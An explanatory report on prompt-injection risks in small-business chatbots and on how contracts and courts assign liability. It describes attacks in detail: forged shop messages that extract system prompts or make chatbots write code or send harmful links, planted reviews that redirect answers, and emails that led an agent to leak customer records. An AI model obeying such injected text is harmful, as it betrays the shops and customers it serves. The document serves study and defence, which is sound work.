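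Some plugins had simpler faults that an owner could hardly have known about. One connected to OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the key that charges usage to the owner's account. *Wild Chatbots*, an early poster from the same project by Landerer, Martinez and colleagues, reports that three plugins on more than 250 university websites exposed documents that administrators had supplied, some of which may not have been meant for the public.

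### Customer reviews with the shop's authority

Fifteen of the plugins can crawl the shop's website and pass what they find to the chatbot. The crawlers mostly throw away the page's structure and keep its visible text. A person can tell a review from the shop's own description by its position, stars and reviewer's name, but in the crawler's copy the two run together. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, all 15 crawlers collected text that visitors had written.

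The plugin must then label the text before passing it to the model. The safest label is the one for tool output, which the instruction hierarchy gives the least authority. Only one of the 15 plugins used it, and that plugin relied on OpenAI's own retrieval service, so its developers may not have chosen the label themselves. Three plugins labeled the text as the customer's words, and four labeled it as the chatbot's.

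The other seven plugins gave the text their crawler collected the same authority as the shop's instructions. In April 2025 they were on about 12,900 of the 17,474 sites, or nearly three-quarters, though some of those sites presumably didn't use the crawler. On a site that did, the plugin might add a stranger's review to the shop's system prompt, however strict the shop had made it.

Far fewer shops had exposed their chatbots in this way. Kaya and colleagues randomly sampled 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 showed them on product pages. When the researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about particular customers' complaints, 13 gave details from the reviews.

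The real figure is probably above 13%, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. But even if it were twice as high, most of these shops' chatbots would have no access to reviews. Visitors' text can also reach chatbots through forums, guest articles and support threads, which this test didn't cover. Khodayari and colleagues rarely found injections in text posted by visitors, so few people seem to be trying this so far.

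Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, a program that could help a plugin company keep reviews out of the text its chatbots use. It groups the text on a page by its position in the page's code, then uses a language model to identify the groups that look like comments, from signs such as usernames and dates. The site owner can then exclude those parts. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found all the right parts and wrongly flagged one other. It cost about $0.05 a page, or about $10 for a shop with 200 pages. An attacker could try to disguise a review as the shop's own text. The peer reviewers who accepted the study for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that nobody had tested its defences against strong attacks of that kind.

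### Copied system prompts

The researchers needed to see the chatbots' system prompts, which are normally hidden, to find out what instructions owners give them. They randomly chose 300 sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt worked 1% of the time, while forged messages got 219 of the chatbots to reveal it.

Most owners had changed very little. Of the 219 prompts, 76% were minor variants of published templates, mainly the plugin company's own, and 31% were exact copies. Owners typically added a name for the chatbot, the firm's address or a preferred tone of voice. About 5% of the prompts told the chatbot to collect personal details such as names. The plugin company and the model provider would also receive those details, which could put the owner in breach of privacy law.

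The 81 chatbots that did not reveal their prompts may have had more unusual ones, so 76% could be too high an estimate of the share of the plugin's customers who use variants of templates. But even if all 81 owners had written their prompts from scratch, variants of templates would still make up about 55% of the sample. All the sites used one company's plugin, and owners may behave differently where a plugin offers worse templates or none.

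About 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to refuse questions outside its job. None of the surveys of AI security found any protection nearly as common. All of the plugin company's templates contained an instruction of this kind, and owners had the protection because they left it in, so the figure doesn't show that almost every owner had thought about misuse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to spread a fix among small firms, provided that the company writing the template gets it right.

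The most common template was the basis for 36% of the prompts, and the second most common for 33%. An attacker who finds wording that defeats either template has a fair chance of using it successfully on about a third of the company's sites.

### What stricter templates prevented

Kaya and colleagues then built a simulated shop for reusable water bottles and attacked its chatbot under three system prompts. The first, based on the most common template, gave the chatbot a sales role with few limits. The second, based on the next most common, told it not to do anything unrelated to that role. The third also explicitly banned computer programming. The first prompt may be weaker than those most sites used, because it leaves out the template's instruction to refuse questions that the supplied information doesn't cover.

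The researchers tried to make the chatbot write computer code, reveal its system prompt, or misuse a tool. The tool was meant to alert a staff channel when a customer mentioned certain topics, but they tried to make it send a harmful link to the whole company. They ran each attack ten times on each of 11 models.

The table shows how the five OpenAI models responded when the attacker forged a message from the shop. They were the only models that accepted such messages. When sent as an ordinary customer's message, the same attacks succeeded against these models at most 12% of the time, and usually not at all.

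| Attacker's aim | Loose prompt | Stricter prompt | Stricter prompt that bans coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get computer code | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Get the system prompt | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Send staff a harmful link | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Under the loose prompt, a request for code failed every time with the customer's label and nearly always worked with the shop's. The label evidently has a large effect on these models, which qualifies the result from Ye and colleagues, whose probes of a small open model suggested that it relied mostly on how a text sounded.

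A stricter template did help against requests for code, most of all when it named what the shop wanted to prevent. This is of some use to owners, because people who use a shop's chatbot as a free programming assistant run up the shop's bill. But the owner has to know what to ban, and a list of banned tasks will always leave something out.

Stricter templates did not protect the tool. The figures rise as the prompt gets stricter, but this is weak evidence that strictness makes things worse, because each figure covers only five models and a model tended to fail either every time or never. The change from 40% to 60% comes from one model. More worryingly, all three Google models sent the harmful link every time, under every prompt, even when the attack came as an ordinary customer's message. A plugin company could fix the vulnerability in its conversation history and still leave those chatbots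 open to this attack.

The plugin company also supplies the tool's instructions as a template. When the researchers had a language model add explicit rules to these instructions, such as using only the channel and topics already listed, attacks succeeded 40% to 75% less often. The attackers did not adapt to the new rules, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often. In April 2025, the most popular plugin had 144 chatbots with tools switched on, about 2% of the sites that used it. But the company had introduced tools only that February, and 42 of those chatbots already had tools that their owners had built themselves.

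In a separate test, a planted product review told the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the results when an innocent customer asked about a bottle. With the loose prompt, this worked about 40% of the time if the plugin added the review to the system prompt, and 13% of the time if it used the tool label. The stricter prompt reduced those figures to about 35% and 6%. The plugin company's choice of label therefore affected the success rate far more than the owner's choice of template.

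The stronger models were often the worst affected when the plugin added the review to the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction nine times out of ten under the loose prompt, but only one time in ten when the review had the tool label. The smaller GPT-4o mini never followed it. Kaya and colleagues think models that are better at following a system prompt are also better at following whatever someone else has added to it. Providers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact percentages are out of date, but a plugin that mislabels text will keep doing so when its customers move to a newer model.

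### One repair and thousands of websites

In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told all eight plugin developers about the unchecked conversation history. Four replied within three days. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its own servers, where visitors couldn't alter it, and had written stricter templates.

The developer of the second most popular plugin acknowledged the problem but kept the behaviour, explaining that some customers' workflows depend on changing messages. It called the matter "a delicate balance". Its plugin now records a warning when it detects a forged message. None of the other six had fixed the flaw by the time the study appeared, although two had replied and one promptly fixed a different fault.

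The figures below, which combine the researchers' counts for each plugin, show how much depended on a single company.

| | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All sites with one of the 17 plugins | 10,417 | 17,474 |
| Sites with the most popular plugin | 4,000, exposed | 7,600, repaired |
| Sites with the seven other plugins that had the flaw | 3,800, exposed | 5,700, exposed |
| Share of all sites exposed | 75% | 33% |

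If the most popular plugin had kept the flaw, the exposed share in April would have been 76%. The repair protected the roughly 4,000 sites that already used the plugin, and the thousands that adopted it later were safe from the start. No owner had to read a warning, judge a risk or spend any money. Meanwhile, the number of exposed sites using the other seven plugins rose by half. These counts include sites where the chatbot doesn't work, so the number of chatbots that someone could attack is smaller.

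The company could repair the popular plugin so quickly partly because it is a commercial service that runs on the company's own computers. The second most popular is a WordPress plugin, which runs on each owner's server. Even if its developer changed its mind and made a fix, every site would have to install a new version. For example, Robinson found two ordinary security flaws in version 2.4.3 of AI Engine, and its developer corrected them in version 2.4.8, but an owner who stayed on the old version would still have had both.

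A new template spreads less easily than a change to the company's servers. Owners who set up a chatbot after December 2024 could start from the stricter text, but those who had already copied the old template into their settings would presumably keep it until they or the company replaced it. The company had rarely updated its templates before the researchers contacted it, so owners had little reason to check for a new one.

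The same company did nothing about customer reviews, though Kaya and colleagues had reported that problem too. The developer of the second most popular plugin didn't act on it either. The company may have treated the two problems differently because one takes less effort to fix. Checking whether a conversation has been changed is a familiar task with a complete solution, and most customers would never notice the check. Separating reviews from a shop's own text is harder and sometimes goes wrong. It can also take away something customers like, since a chatbot that has read the reviews can tell a shopper whether a pair of boots runs small.

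The researchers suspect that the new templates banned coding because customers had reported abuse. If so, the company heard about the misuse that showed up on its customers' bills. A planted review that misled a shopper would be much less likely to produce a complaint.

### Protections the customer has to switch on

A product is secure by default if its protections are on unless the customer turns them off. Microsoft's Foundry, a service for building with AI models, partly fits this description. According to Microsoft's documentation for the older version of the Foundry portal, default protections for all models except audio models cover hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm, protected material such as copyrighted text, and prompt injection by users. More generally, Microsoft assigns each model a standard guardrail unless the customer chooses another.

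Firms that deploy chatbots have to turn on some protections against instructions hidden in documents themselves. Microsoft offers a form of spotlighting, or marking of retrieved text, but leaves it off by default. Its version converts each document into base-64, an encoding that the model can read but that looks nothing like the instructions around it. Microsoft doesn't charge directly for this, but the encoding makes ordinary English text about a third longer. Firms pay for the extra tokens, and a long document may no longer fit into the model's input. The chatbot also occasionally confuses users by telling them that the text was encoded.

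These side effects are a fair reason to leave the feature off. If a supplier switches it on for everyone, customers whose chatbots never read a stranger's text get the side effects without the benefit. Spotlighting also does little against an attacker who adapts, though it would probably stop many cruder attacks. A shop whose chatbot reads customer reviews needs that protection but may never find the setting.

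Agents raise a similar problem. Microsoft has a control that checks whether an agent is still doing the task it was given, and can block a tool, pause the agent or call in a person if it isn't, but customers of the company's agent service have to opt in. They can also choose which stages of an agent's work a guardrail covers. In Microsoft's example, a filter for violent content checks the user's questions and the final answer but not what passes between the model and its tools. A firm that set up its prompt injection guardrail in a similar way could truthfully say it had one, even though a hijacked agent would do most of its damage in the stages the guardrail didn't check.

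A deployer may also lack protections that a model provider builds into its own app. This became a point of dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to each product word for word.

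In the October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were out of date or wrong on a stated fact. Gardner judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Claude scored poorly on a nonprofit's test, and Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results from Claude's website. If that is right, missing safeguards don't explain the poor score.

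Anthropic's response still matters to deployers because they build their chatbots on the developer interface. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes the company's work to direct people to accurate voting information. Its figures on how people ask about elections come from Claude.ai, the company's consumer app. A county that used Claude to answer voters' questions couldn't assume its chatbot would behave like Claude.ai. An official who tried Claude.ai before signing the contract might be testing a better-protected product than the county would get. The county should run its test questions through its own chatbot, and would probably have to add the link to the official polling-place page itself.

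### Published examples and copied code

Suppliers also shape what their customers build by publishing examples. Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents without programming, with an account of how the consulting firm McKinsey used it for customer service. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) reports that Tamir Ishay Sharbat and Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity built an agent modelled on McKinsey's and attacked that instead of McKinsey itself.

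Sharbat sent the agent a series of emails that looked like customer enquiries but contained instructions. The agent first revealed which data and tools it could use, and then emailed him customer records from its Salesforce database. Nobody at the imaginary firm had to click on anything. Sharbat said that agents like this often have filters on their input and output, but nothing between the model and its tools.

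The example was weak because its agent could read email from anyone, look up any customer and write back to the sender. Each of these abilities is useful for customer service, so a firm that followed the example would have little reason to question the combination. A rule in ordinary code that let the agent see only the record of the customer it was answering would have protected nearly all of the database, whatever instructions the emails contained.

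*Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's account of its own research, reports more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. An attacker could find these agents, but many of them may have had no customer records to steal. There is no published count of how many resemble Microsoft's example.

Microsoft paid an $8,000 reward and blocked the attack. But SC Media reports that Bargury doesn't think this solved the problem, because an attacker can reword the instructions. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is consistent with what Nasr and colleagues found about filters. Microsoft could block that wording for all its customers at once. It can't as easily decide what each agent should have access to, because only the customer knows what its agent is for.

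An optional feature can cause the same trouble once a customer adds it. The researchers also hijacked Salesforce's Einstein assistant and changed the email addresses in a firm's customer records, so that replies would go to the attacker. *Pwn the Enterprise* says that this affected users who had enabled a ready-made action from Salesforce's library. Those users could reasonably have expected an action from the supplier's own library to be safe.

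Programmers who build the software underneath chatbots copy from one another too. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a flaw that the security company Oligo found in several inference servers, the programs that run a language model and return its answers. The flaw, which is unrelated to prompt injection, came from using a Python tool called pickle to unpack messages that arrived over the network. Pickle can run code while it unpacks a message, so a stranger who could reach the server might be able to take it over.

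Oligo first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta fixed it in October 2024. The same mistake then turned up in other projects, which Meta's fix didn't protect because each had its own copy of the weak code. The developers of vLLM and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM fixed their copies in May 2025, and Modular fixed its Max Server in June. In November 2025 Lumelsky reported that SGLang, another widely used server, had only incomplete fixes and that Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

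Lumelsky blames copying, and the evidence is good for some of the projects. The faulty file in SGLang begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular borrowed from both. He gives no such evidence for Meta or NVIDIA. Their programmers may have made the same mistake separately, because the popular messaging library ZeroMQ has a convenient Python function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle in one step. Lumelsky notes that documentation rarely warns of the danger in such functions, and that ChatGPT tends to repeat common code examples whether or not they are safe. A safe format in the library's easiest function would have prevented the mistake for programmers who copied the code and for those who wrote their own.

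## How contracts, courts and laws divide responsibility

A shop's chatbot may use one company's model and another company's plugin. If it misleads a customer, all three could probably have helped prevent it. Suppliers try to settle in advance who does what, through contracts and published guidance. Courts and lawmakers decide who is responsible to the customer, and so far they have paid little attention to the suppliers' arrangements.

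### From data centres to chatbots

The guidance takes its form from cloud computing. A firm with its own data centre has to secure everything in it. When a firm rents computers from a cloud company, both need to know who does what, so suppliers publish a division of security duties called a shared-responsibility model. Under AWS's *Shared responsibility*, Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets customers share a machine, while the customer updates the operating system it runs there and sets the firewall. According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, customers have the most to do when they rent bare computing power and the least when they rent finished software.

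Microsoft extends this model to AI with three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A firm that builds its own chatbot on Microsoft's platform has to secure the application and its use. If it buys a finished product such as Copilot, Microsoft secures the application too, and the firm mainly has to manage its users and data. Microsoft recommends starting with finished products because they require the least expertise. That advice helps Microsoft sell Copilot, but it is probably right for a firm without engineers.

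Amazon leaves more to the customer. In *Prompt injection security*, a guide for users of its Bedrock service, AWS writes that responsibility for preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer". It compares this to SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure database and customers have to write safe queries.

The comparison is unfair to customers. A model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so AWS is assigning them a duty that nobody can fully carry out. Two of the practices it recommends, removing special characters from input and using parameterised queries, would do almost nothing to stop an instruction written in plain English. Its advice to test the application, add a guardrail and grant only the access the application needs is much sounder.

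AWS had no shared-responsibility model specifically for AI by May 2026, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. AWS does have an *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts agents into four groups by how much they can do alone. A chatbot that only looks up orders belongs in the first group, one that proposes refunds for an employee to approve belongs in the second, and one that issues refunds itself belongs in the third. The fourth is for agents that start tasks without anyone asking. The controls become more demanding from group to group, and AWS expects the organisation that runs the agent to put most of them in place.

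### Seven duties for one shop

CoSAI wants every component of an AI system to have exactly one accountable party. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to extract personal data from a customer chatbot. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform has to keep one customer's systems separate from another's. The application's developer should have built guardrails and restricted the chatbot's access to data. The firm that deployed the chatbot should have decided which data the chatbot could reach and prepared an incident plan.

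The table below applies CoSAI's guidance to a shop's support chatbot. The last column is a judgement about whether the guidance gives each duty a clear owner.

| Duty | Shop builds on a rented platform | Shop buys a finished chatbot | Clear owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Model provider | Model provider | Yes |
| Filters | Shop, with basic ones from the platform | Vendor | No, because CoSAI elsewhere makes the model provider accountable for content filtering |
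| System prompt | Shop | Vendor | Not if the shop edits the vendor's template |
| Retrieved content | Shared | Vendor | No |
| Tool permissions | Shop | Vendor builds the tools, shop sets the business rules | Partly |
| Monitoring | Platform tracks usage, shop handles incidents | Vendor supplies usage figures | Nobody clearly checks answers for accuracy |
| Customer redress | Not assigned | Not assigned | No |

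It is hard to name a single owner for the content a chatbot retrieves. When a shop buys a finished chatbot, CoSAI's guidance makes the vendor accountable for the documents the chatbot retrieves, but only the shop can correct an out-of-date returns page. The shop can't, however, change the label that the vendor's software puts on a customer review. If the guidance listed correcting content and labelling it as separate jobs, each would have an obvious owner.

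CoSAI's framework covers who is accountable but not what happens when they fail, so it leaves redress to contracts and the law. It also takes a lot of work to adopt. The plan allows 30 days for listing systems and vendors, then 90 days for setting up a committee with a lead for each of five layers, and then a year for refinement. A bank could do this, but a shop with six employees can't fill the committee, so it will accept whatever division of responsibility its vendor has written into the contract.

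### What suppliers' terms leave to the shop

Suppliers' terms put most of the legal risk on their customers. Microsoft tells firms that build agents with its Foundry tools that they are responsible for meeting all laws and safety standards that apply to those agents. This includes agents made from Microsoft's own catalogue and code samples, so a firm that copies a weak example is legally responsible for it. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage IT systems, says that a firm building on someone else's model has to follow the provider's terms and make sure its own customers follow them too.

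The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 made customers responsible for checking whether the model's output was accurate enough for their purpose. Both companies promised to defend paying customers against certain copyright and other intellectual property claims, but that doesn't help a shop whose chatbot has invented a refund. Both also generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. A shop that paid £20 a month could therefore recover at most £240, even if it proved that the provider was to blame for a £50,000 loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate better terms.

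Many shops don't even have that claim. A shop that uses a commercial plugin service can usually rely only on its contract with the plugin company.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

None of these contracts binds the customer who got the wrong answer. The best-known ruling on what a firm owes such a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

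Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip.

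Moffatt bought flights in both directions and applied for the refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but not the refund.

At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". That wording is his, though the separate-entity theory is often attributed to the airline. He found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

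Moffatt also had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, a failure to take reasonable care in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada replied that the correct policy was available through the link. Rivers asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a well-written disclaimer would have helped.

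Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. He appears to have made two $10 mistakes in adding up the fares, both in Air Canada's favour, so by his own method the damages should have been $670.88.

The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Higgins, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, points out that it applies only to this dispute. The airline, represented by an employee, left several of its arguments unsupported. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care but didn't say what would have been enough, so other firms can't learn from the case which protections to adopt. The airline also didn't say what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it may well have been repeating an error in a human-written script.

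The ruling makes a firm bear more of the harm, but only when customers pursue a claim. Moffatt kept a screenshot, wrote emails for months and went to a tribunal, all for a few hundred dollars. Most people would probably have given up. If only one misled passenger in fifty goes that far, a firm that pays every successful claim in full bears only about 2% of the total loss.

### Later rulings

A German case in 2026 dealt more directly with a deployer that blamed its technology. On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, whether its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed any specialist training.

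Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, demanded €260 in costs and a promise, backed by a penalty, that the chatbot's false statement would not be repeated. Aesthetify immediately switched off the chatbot. Its technicians then added an instruction to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and a filter that removes the German word for a specialist doctor. The company still refused to sign or pay. Its refusal to sign may make some sense, because a firm that uses a language model to write its answers takes a real risk by promising never to repeat a false statement, although the filter made that risk much smaller.

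Aesthetify told the Higher Regional Court of Hamm that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it. It said the chatbot's only source was the company's web pages, which contained no false claims about the doctors. It also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles.

The court ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, finding that the company had decided to use the chatbot and had set its limits. The quick repair was evidence of this control. Involving an outside firm did not relieve Aesthetify of responsibility, because that firm was acting on its behalf. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and to pay the €260. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the decision was not final in June, and the court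 had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

An order like this can influence firms more than Moffatt's award. The association didn't have to find a patient who had lost money, and the fine for a repeat could far exceed any single customer's loss. Such an order also doesn't depend on customers suing, which few bother to do over a small sum.

Two weeks later another German court, the regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google couldn't use the legal protections for search engines and companies that host other people's material (LG München I, 2026). *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, and that Google argued users could check the sources themselves. The court rejected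 this argument. Because Google had both built the AI and published its answers, the case can't show how a court would divide blame between a model provider and a shop.

By contrast, a Chinese court ruled for the company whose AI app gave a user named Liang false information about a university campus. The app had promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan. As Cai explains in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court held that an AI isn't a legal person and that its promise didn't bind the company. The company was liable only if it was at fault, and Liang hadn't shown any actual harm. 黎 (2026), in *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元*, a report for a Guangzhou newspaper, adds that the company had to warn users about the service's limits and take the technical measures customary in its industry. The court found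 that the company had met these duties.

The Hangzhou and Air Canada rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Both depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The Chinese app was a general assistant answering a question about an unrelated university, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. A customer has a much better reason to trust a firm about its own policies.

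The Hangzhou court's standard could still slow the spread of fixes. If a company only has to do what is customary in its industry, it doesn't have to adopt a protection that few of its competitors have adopted.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided US case similar to the Canadian and German ones as of June. The law firm thinks courts may be moving towards effectively strict liability, where a company is liable for what the chatbot on its website says even without proof of carelessness. Two cases, one of them under appeal, are weak evidence of a trend, but it would still be risky for a firm to rely on blaming its chatbot.

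The law is less clear on when a firm must honour a bargain its chatbot offers. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's website, cites an anonymous Reddit user whose chatbot offered a customer 80% off, and the customer then placed an order for more than £8,000. The post argues that a business should stand behind its chatbot's words. If a court asked, as Rivers did, whether the customer had reasonably relied on the offer, the seller would find an 80% discount harder to contest than a $1 Chevrolet, because shops sometimes offer large discounts in clearance sales.

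### What legislation requires

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that they can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else shares the fault. A shop sued over its chatbot could therefore still argue that its vendor shares the fault.

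The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest requirements, including those on accuracy and security, for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's products isn't normally one of them. The rule most likely to affect such a chatbot, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires its provider to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act defines "provider" differently from most of the industry, so a shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider. Since August 2025, companies that train general-purpose models have had separate duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on their models.

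The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, will apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who misses out on a refund, or who loses her savings after a hijacked chatbot sends her to a fake login page, would usually have to rely on other laws.

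The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which DSIT published in January 2025, comes closer to describing the actual work. Its 13 principles include testing AI systems and monitoring their behaviour, and it addresses organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so it covers a shop with a chatbot. However, the code is voluntary, and a shop that doesn't follow it faces no penalty under it.

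An ordinary support chatbot in Europe has to be recognisable as a machine, and its owner has to obey the same consumer and data protection laws as any other business. The AI-specific rules don't specify how often the chatbot may be wrong or which attacks it must withstand.

### Should the cheapest preventer pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For chatbots, that often seems to be a supplier. Only the model provider can train the model to resist injected instructions, and a plugin company can protect many shops at once by fixing its plugin, as the repair of the most popular one showed.

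Suppliers may also know more about the mistakes their customers make. In a post on its Copilot Studio tool, Microsoft (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations, including agents that anyone can use without logging in and agents with more privileges than they need. Microsoft gives customers searches they can run in its Defender security product to find these problems. A small firm probably won't run them. Microsoft could instead warn customers when they are about to publish such an agent, which would cost them nothing and reach all of them.

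The opposing argument is that only the deployer knows what its chatbot is for. The mistakes in Microsoft's list come from choices customers make, usually with good intentions, and Microsoft can't always recognise the mistakes. An agent that anyone can use without logging in may be a serious error or a shop's public help desk. Aesthetify knew its doctors' qualifications and Air Canada knew its fare rules, but their model providers had no way to check either.

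If model providers had to pay for every wrong answer about a returns policy, shops would have less reason to keep their policies up to date. Providers would have to charge careful shops for the mistakes of careless ones, or forbid chatbots from discussing refunds at all.

Each argument is right about some of the duties. The shop can correct its returns page and decide whether the chatbot needs access to customers' addresses more cheaply than the vendor can. The vendor can more cheaply stop the chatbot from giving strangers' reviews the same authority as the shop. The vendor could also set a low default limit on refunds and let the shop raise it, which would protect owners who never open the settings.

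The Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan takes a similar view in 张 (2026), *部分用户使用人工智能却被“幻觉”误导*. She wants the law to separate the duties of model providers, deployers and tool suppliers according to how general the model is, how risky the use is, and how the product works. The same article describes an AI app that told a diner it had reserved a table, although it could not contact restaurants. The app later began telling users that it couldn't make bookings. The company running the app could most easily have prevented the error, since it knew what the app could do and could change the answer for every user at once.

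Making the deployer answer to the customer is still a sensible starting point, because the customer knows which shop she dealt with but can't be expected to work out whether the plugin or the model failed. But this only influences suppliers if the shop can recover the money from whichever company was at fault, and liability caps largely prevent that. In the earlier example, the shop would pay its customers £50,000 and recover £240, so the provider would have little financial reason to prevent the next case, apart from protecting its reputation.

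### Expecting the other party to act

Unclear duties can leave a chatbot unprotected even when everyone involved would be willing to protect it. Petri's *AI Shared Responsibility Is Now an MSP Problem* describes this from the point of view of companies that manage other firms' IT. Their clients assume the IT company is handling AI risks, and the conversation after a problem begins with "I thought you handled that". According to CoSAI, the model provider then blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI calls this the typical outcome but gives no figures on how often it happens.

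Suppose a shop and its vendor face a 10% yearly chance of an attack that would cost them £50,000, an expected loss of £5,000 a year. Either can install a check for £1,500 a year that halves the chance of a successful attack. The first check is worth buying because it saves £2,500 a year, but a second would halve the remaining risk and save only £1,250, less than its price. So if one firm has installed a check, the other is right not to. But if each wrongly believes the other has installed one, neither will.

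Splitting the loss equally makes things worse, because the firm that buys the first check then saves only £1,250, while its partner saves the other £1,250. Neither firm buys one, even if both know the chatbot is unprotected. Either firm would buy the check if it bore the whole loss. This is a good reason for CoSAI's rule of one accountable party, and for being wary of contracts that describe a duty as "shared" without dividing it into separate jobs.

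The example assumes that the two checks do the same job, but the vendor's filter and the shop's refund limit do different ones, and a chatbot that handles refunds may need both. The shop can't tell from its dashboard whether the vendor screens retrieved pages for planted instructions, or whether anyone reads the logs. It can ask before signing and have the answer written into the contract. If the vendor says these tasks are the customer's job, the shop at least knows that nobody else is doing them.

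## How warnings reach firms and who acts on them

Even if a shop and its vendor have agreed who does what, the shop may never learn that its chatbot has a weakness. Warnings about ordinary software flaws follow an established process. Someone finds a flaw in a plugin and tells the developer, who releases a corrected version. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), with a description and usually a list of the affected versions. Scanning programs compare that list with a firm's installed software. The shop's IT contractor sees a warning, installs the update and checks that the warning has gone, but needn't understand the flaw.

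A prompt injection flaw can follow the same route if it is in a product that many firms use. But suppose a customer discovers that a shoe shop's chatbot will give the address on any order to anyone who types the order number. The plugin and the model both work as designed, but the shop connected the chatbot to its order records without making it check who was asking. There is no faulty version to list, so an ordinary scanner won't find the problem and an update won't fix it. Other shops that have made the same mistake will not be warned. The customer has to find somebody at the shop who understands the problem, which may be difficult because the website may list no contact other than the chatbot.

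### Reporting a flaw to a vendor

Many companies that build AI products have no public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 such companies. 36% had no public channel, while 40% ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. Model providers did best, with only 8% lacking a channel. The study left out firms that only install a chatbot on their websites, and those firms are probably even harder to reach.

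Only 48 of the companies mentioned flaws specific to AI. The table shows how often their policies accepted or excluded reports of five problems.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
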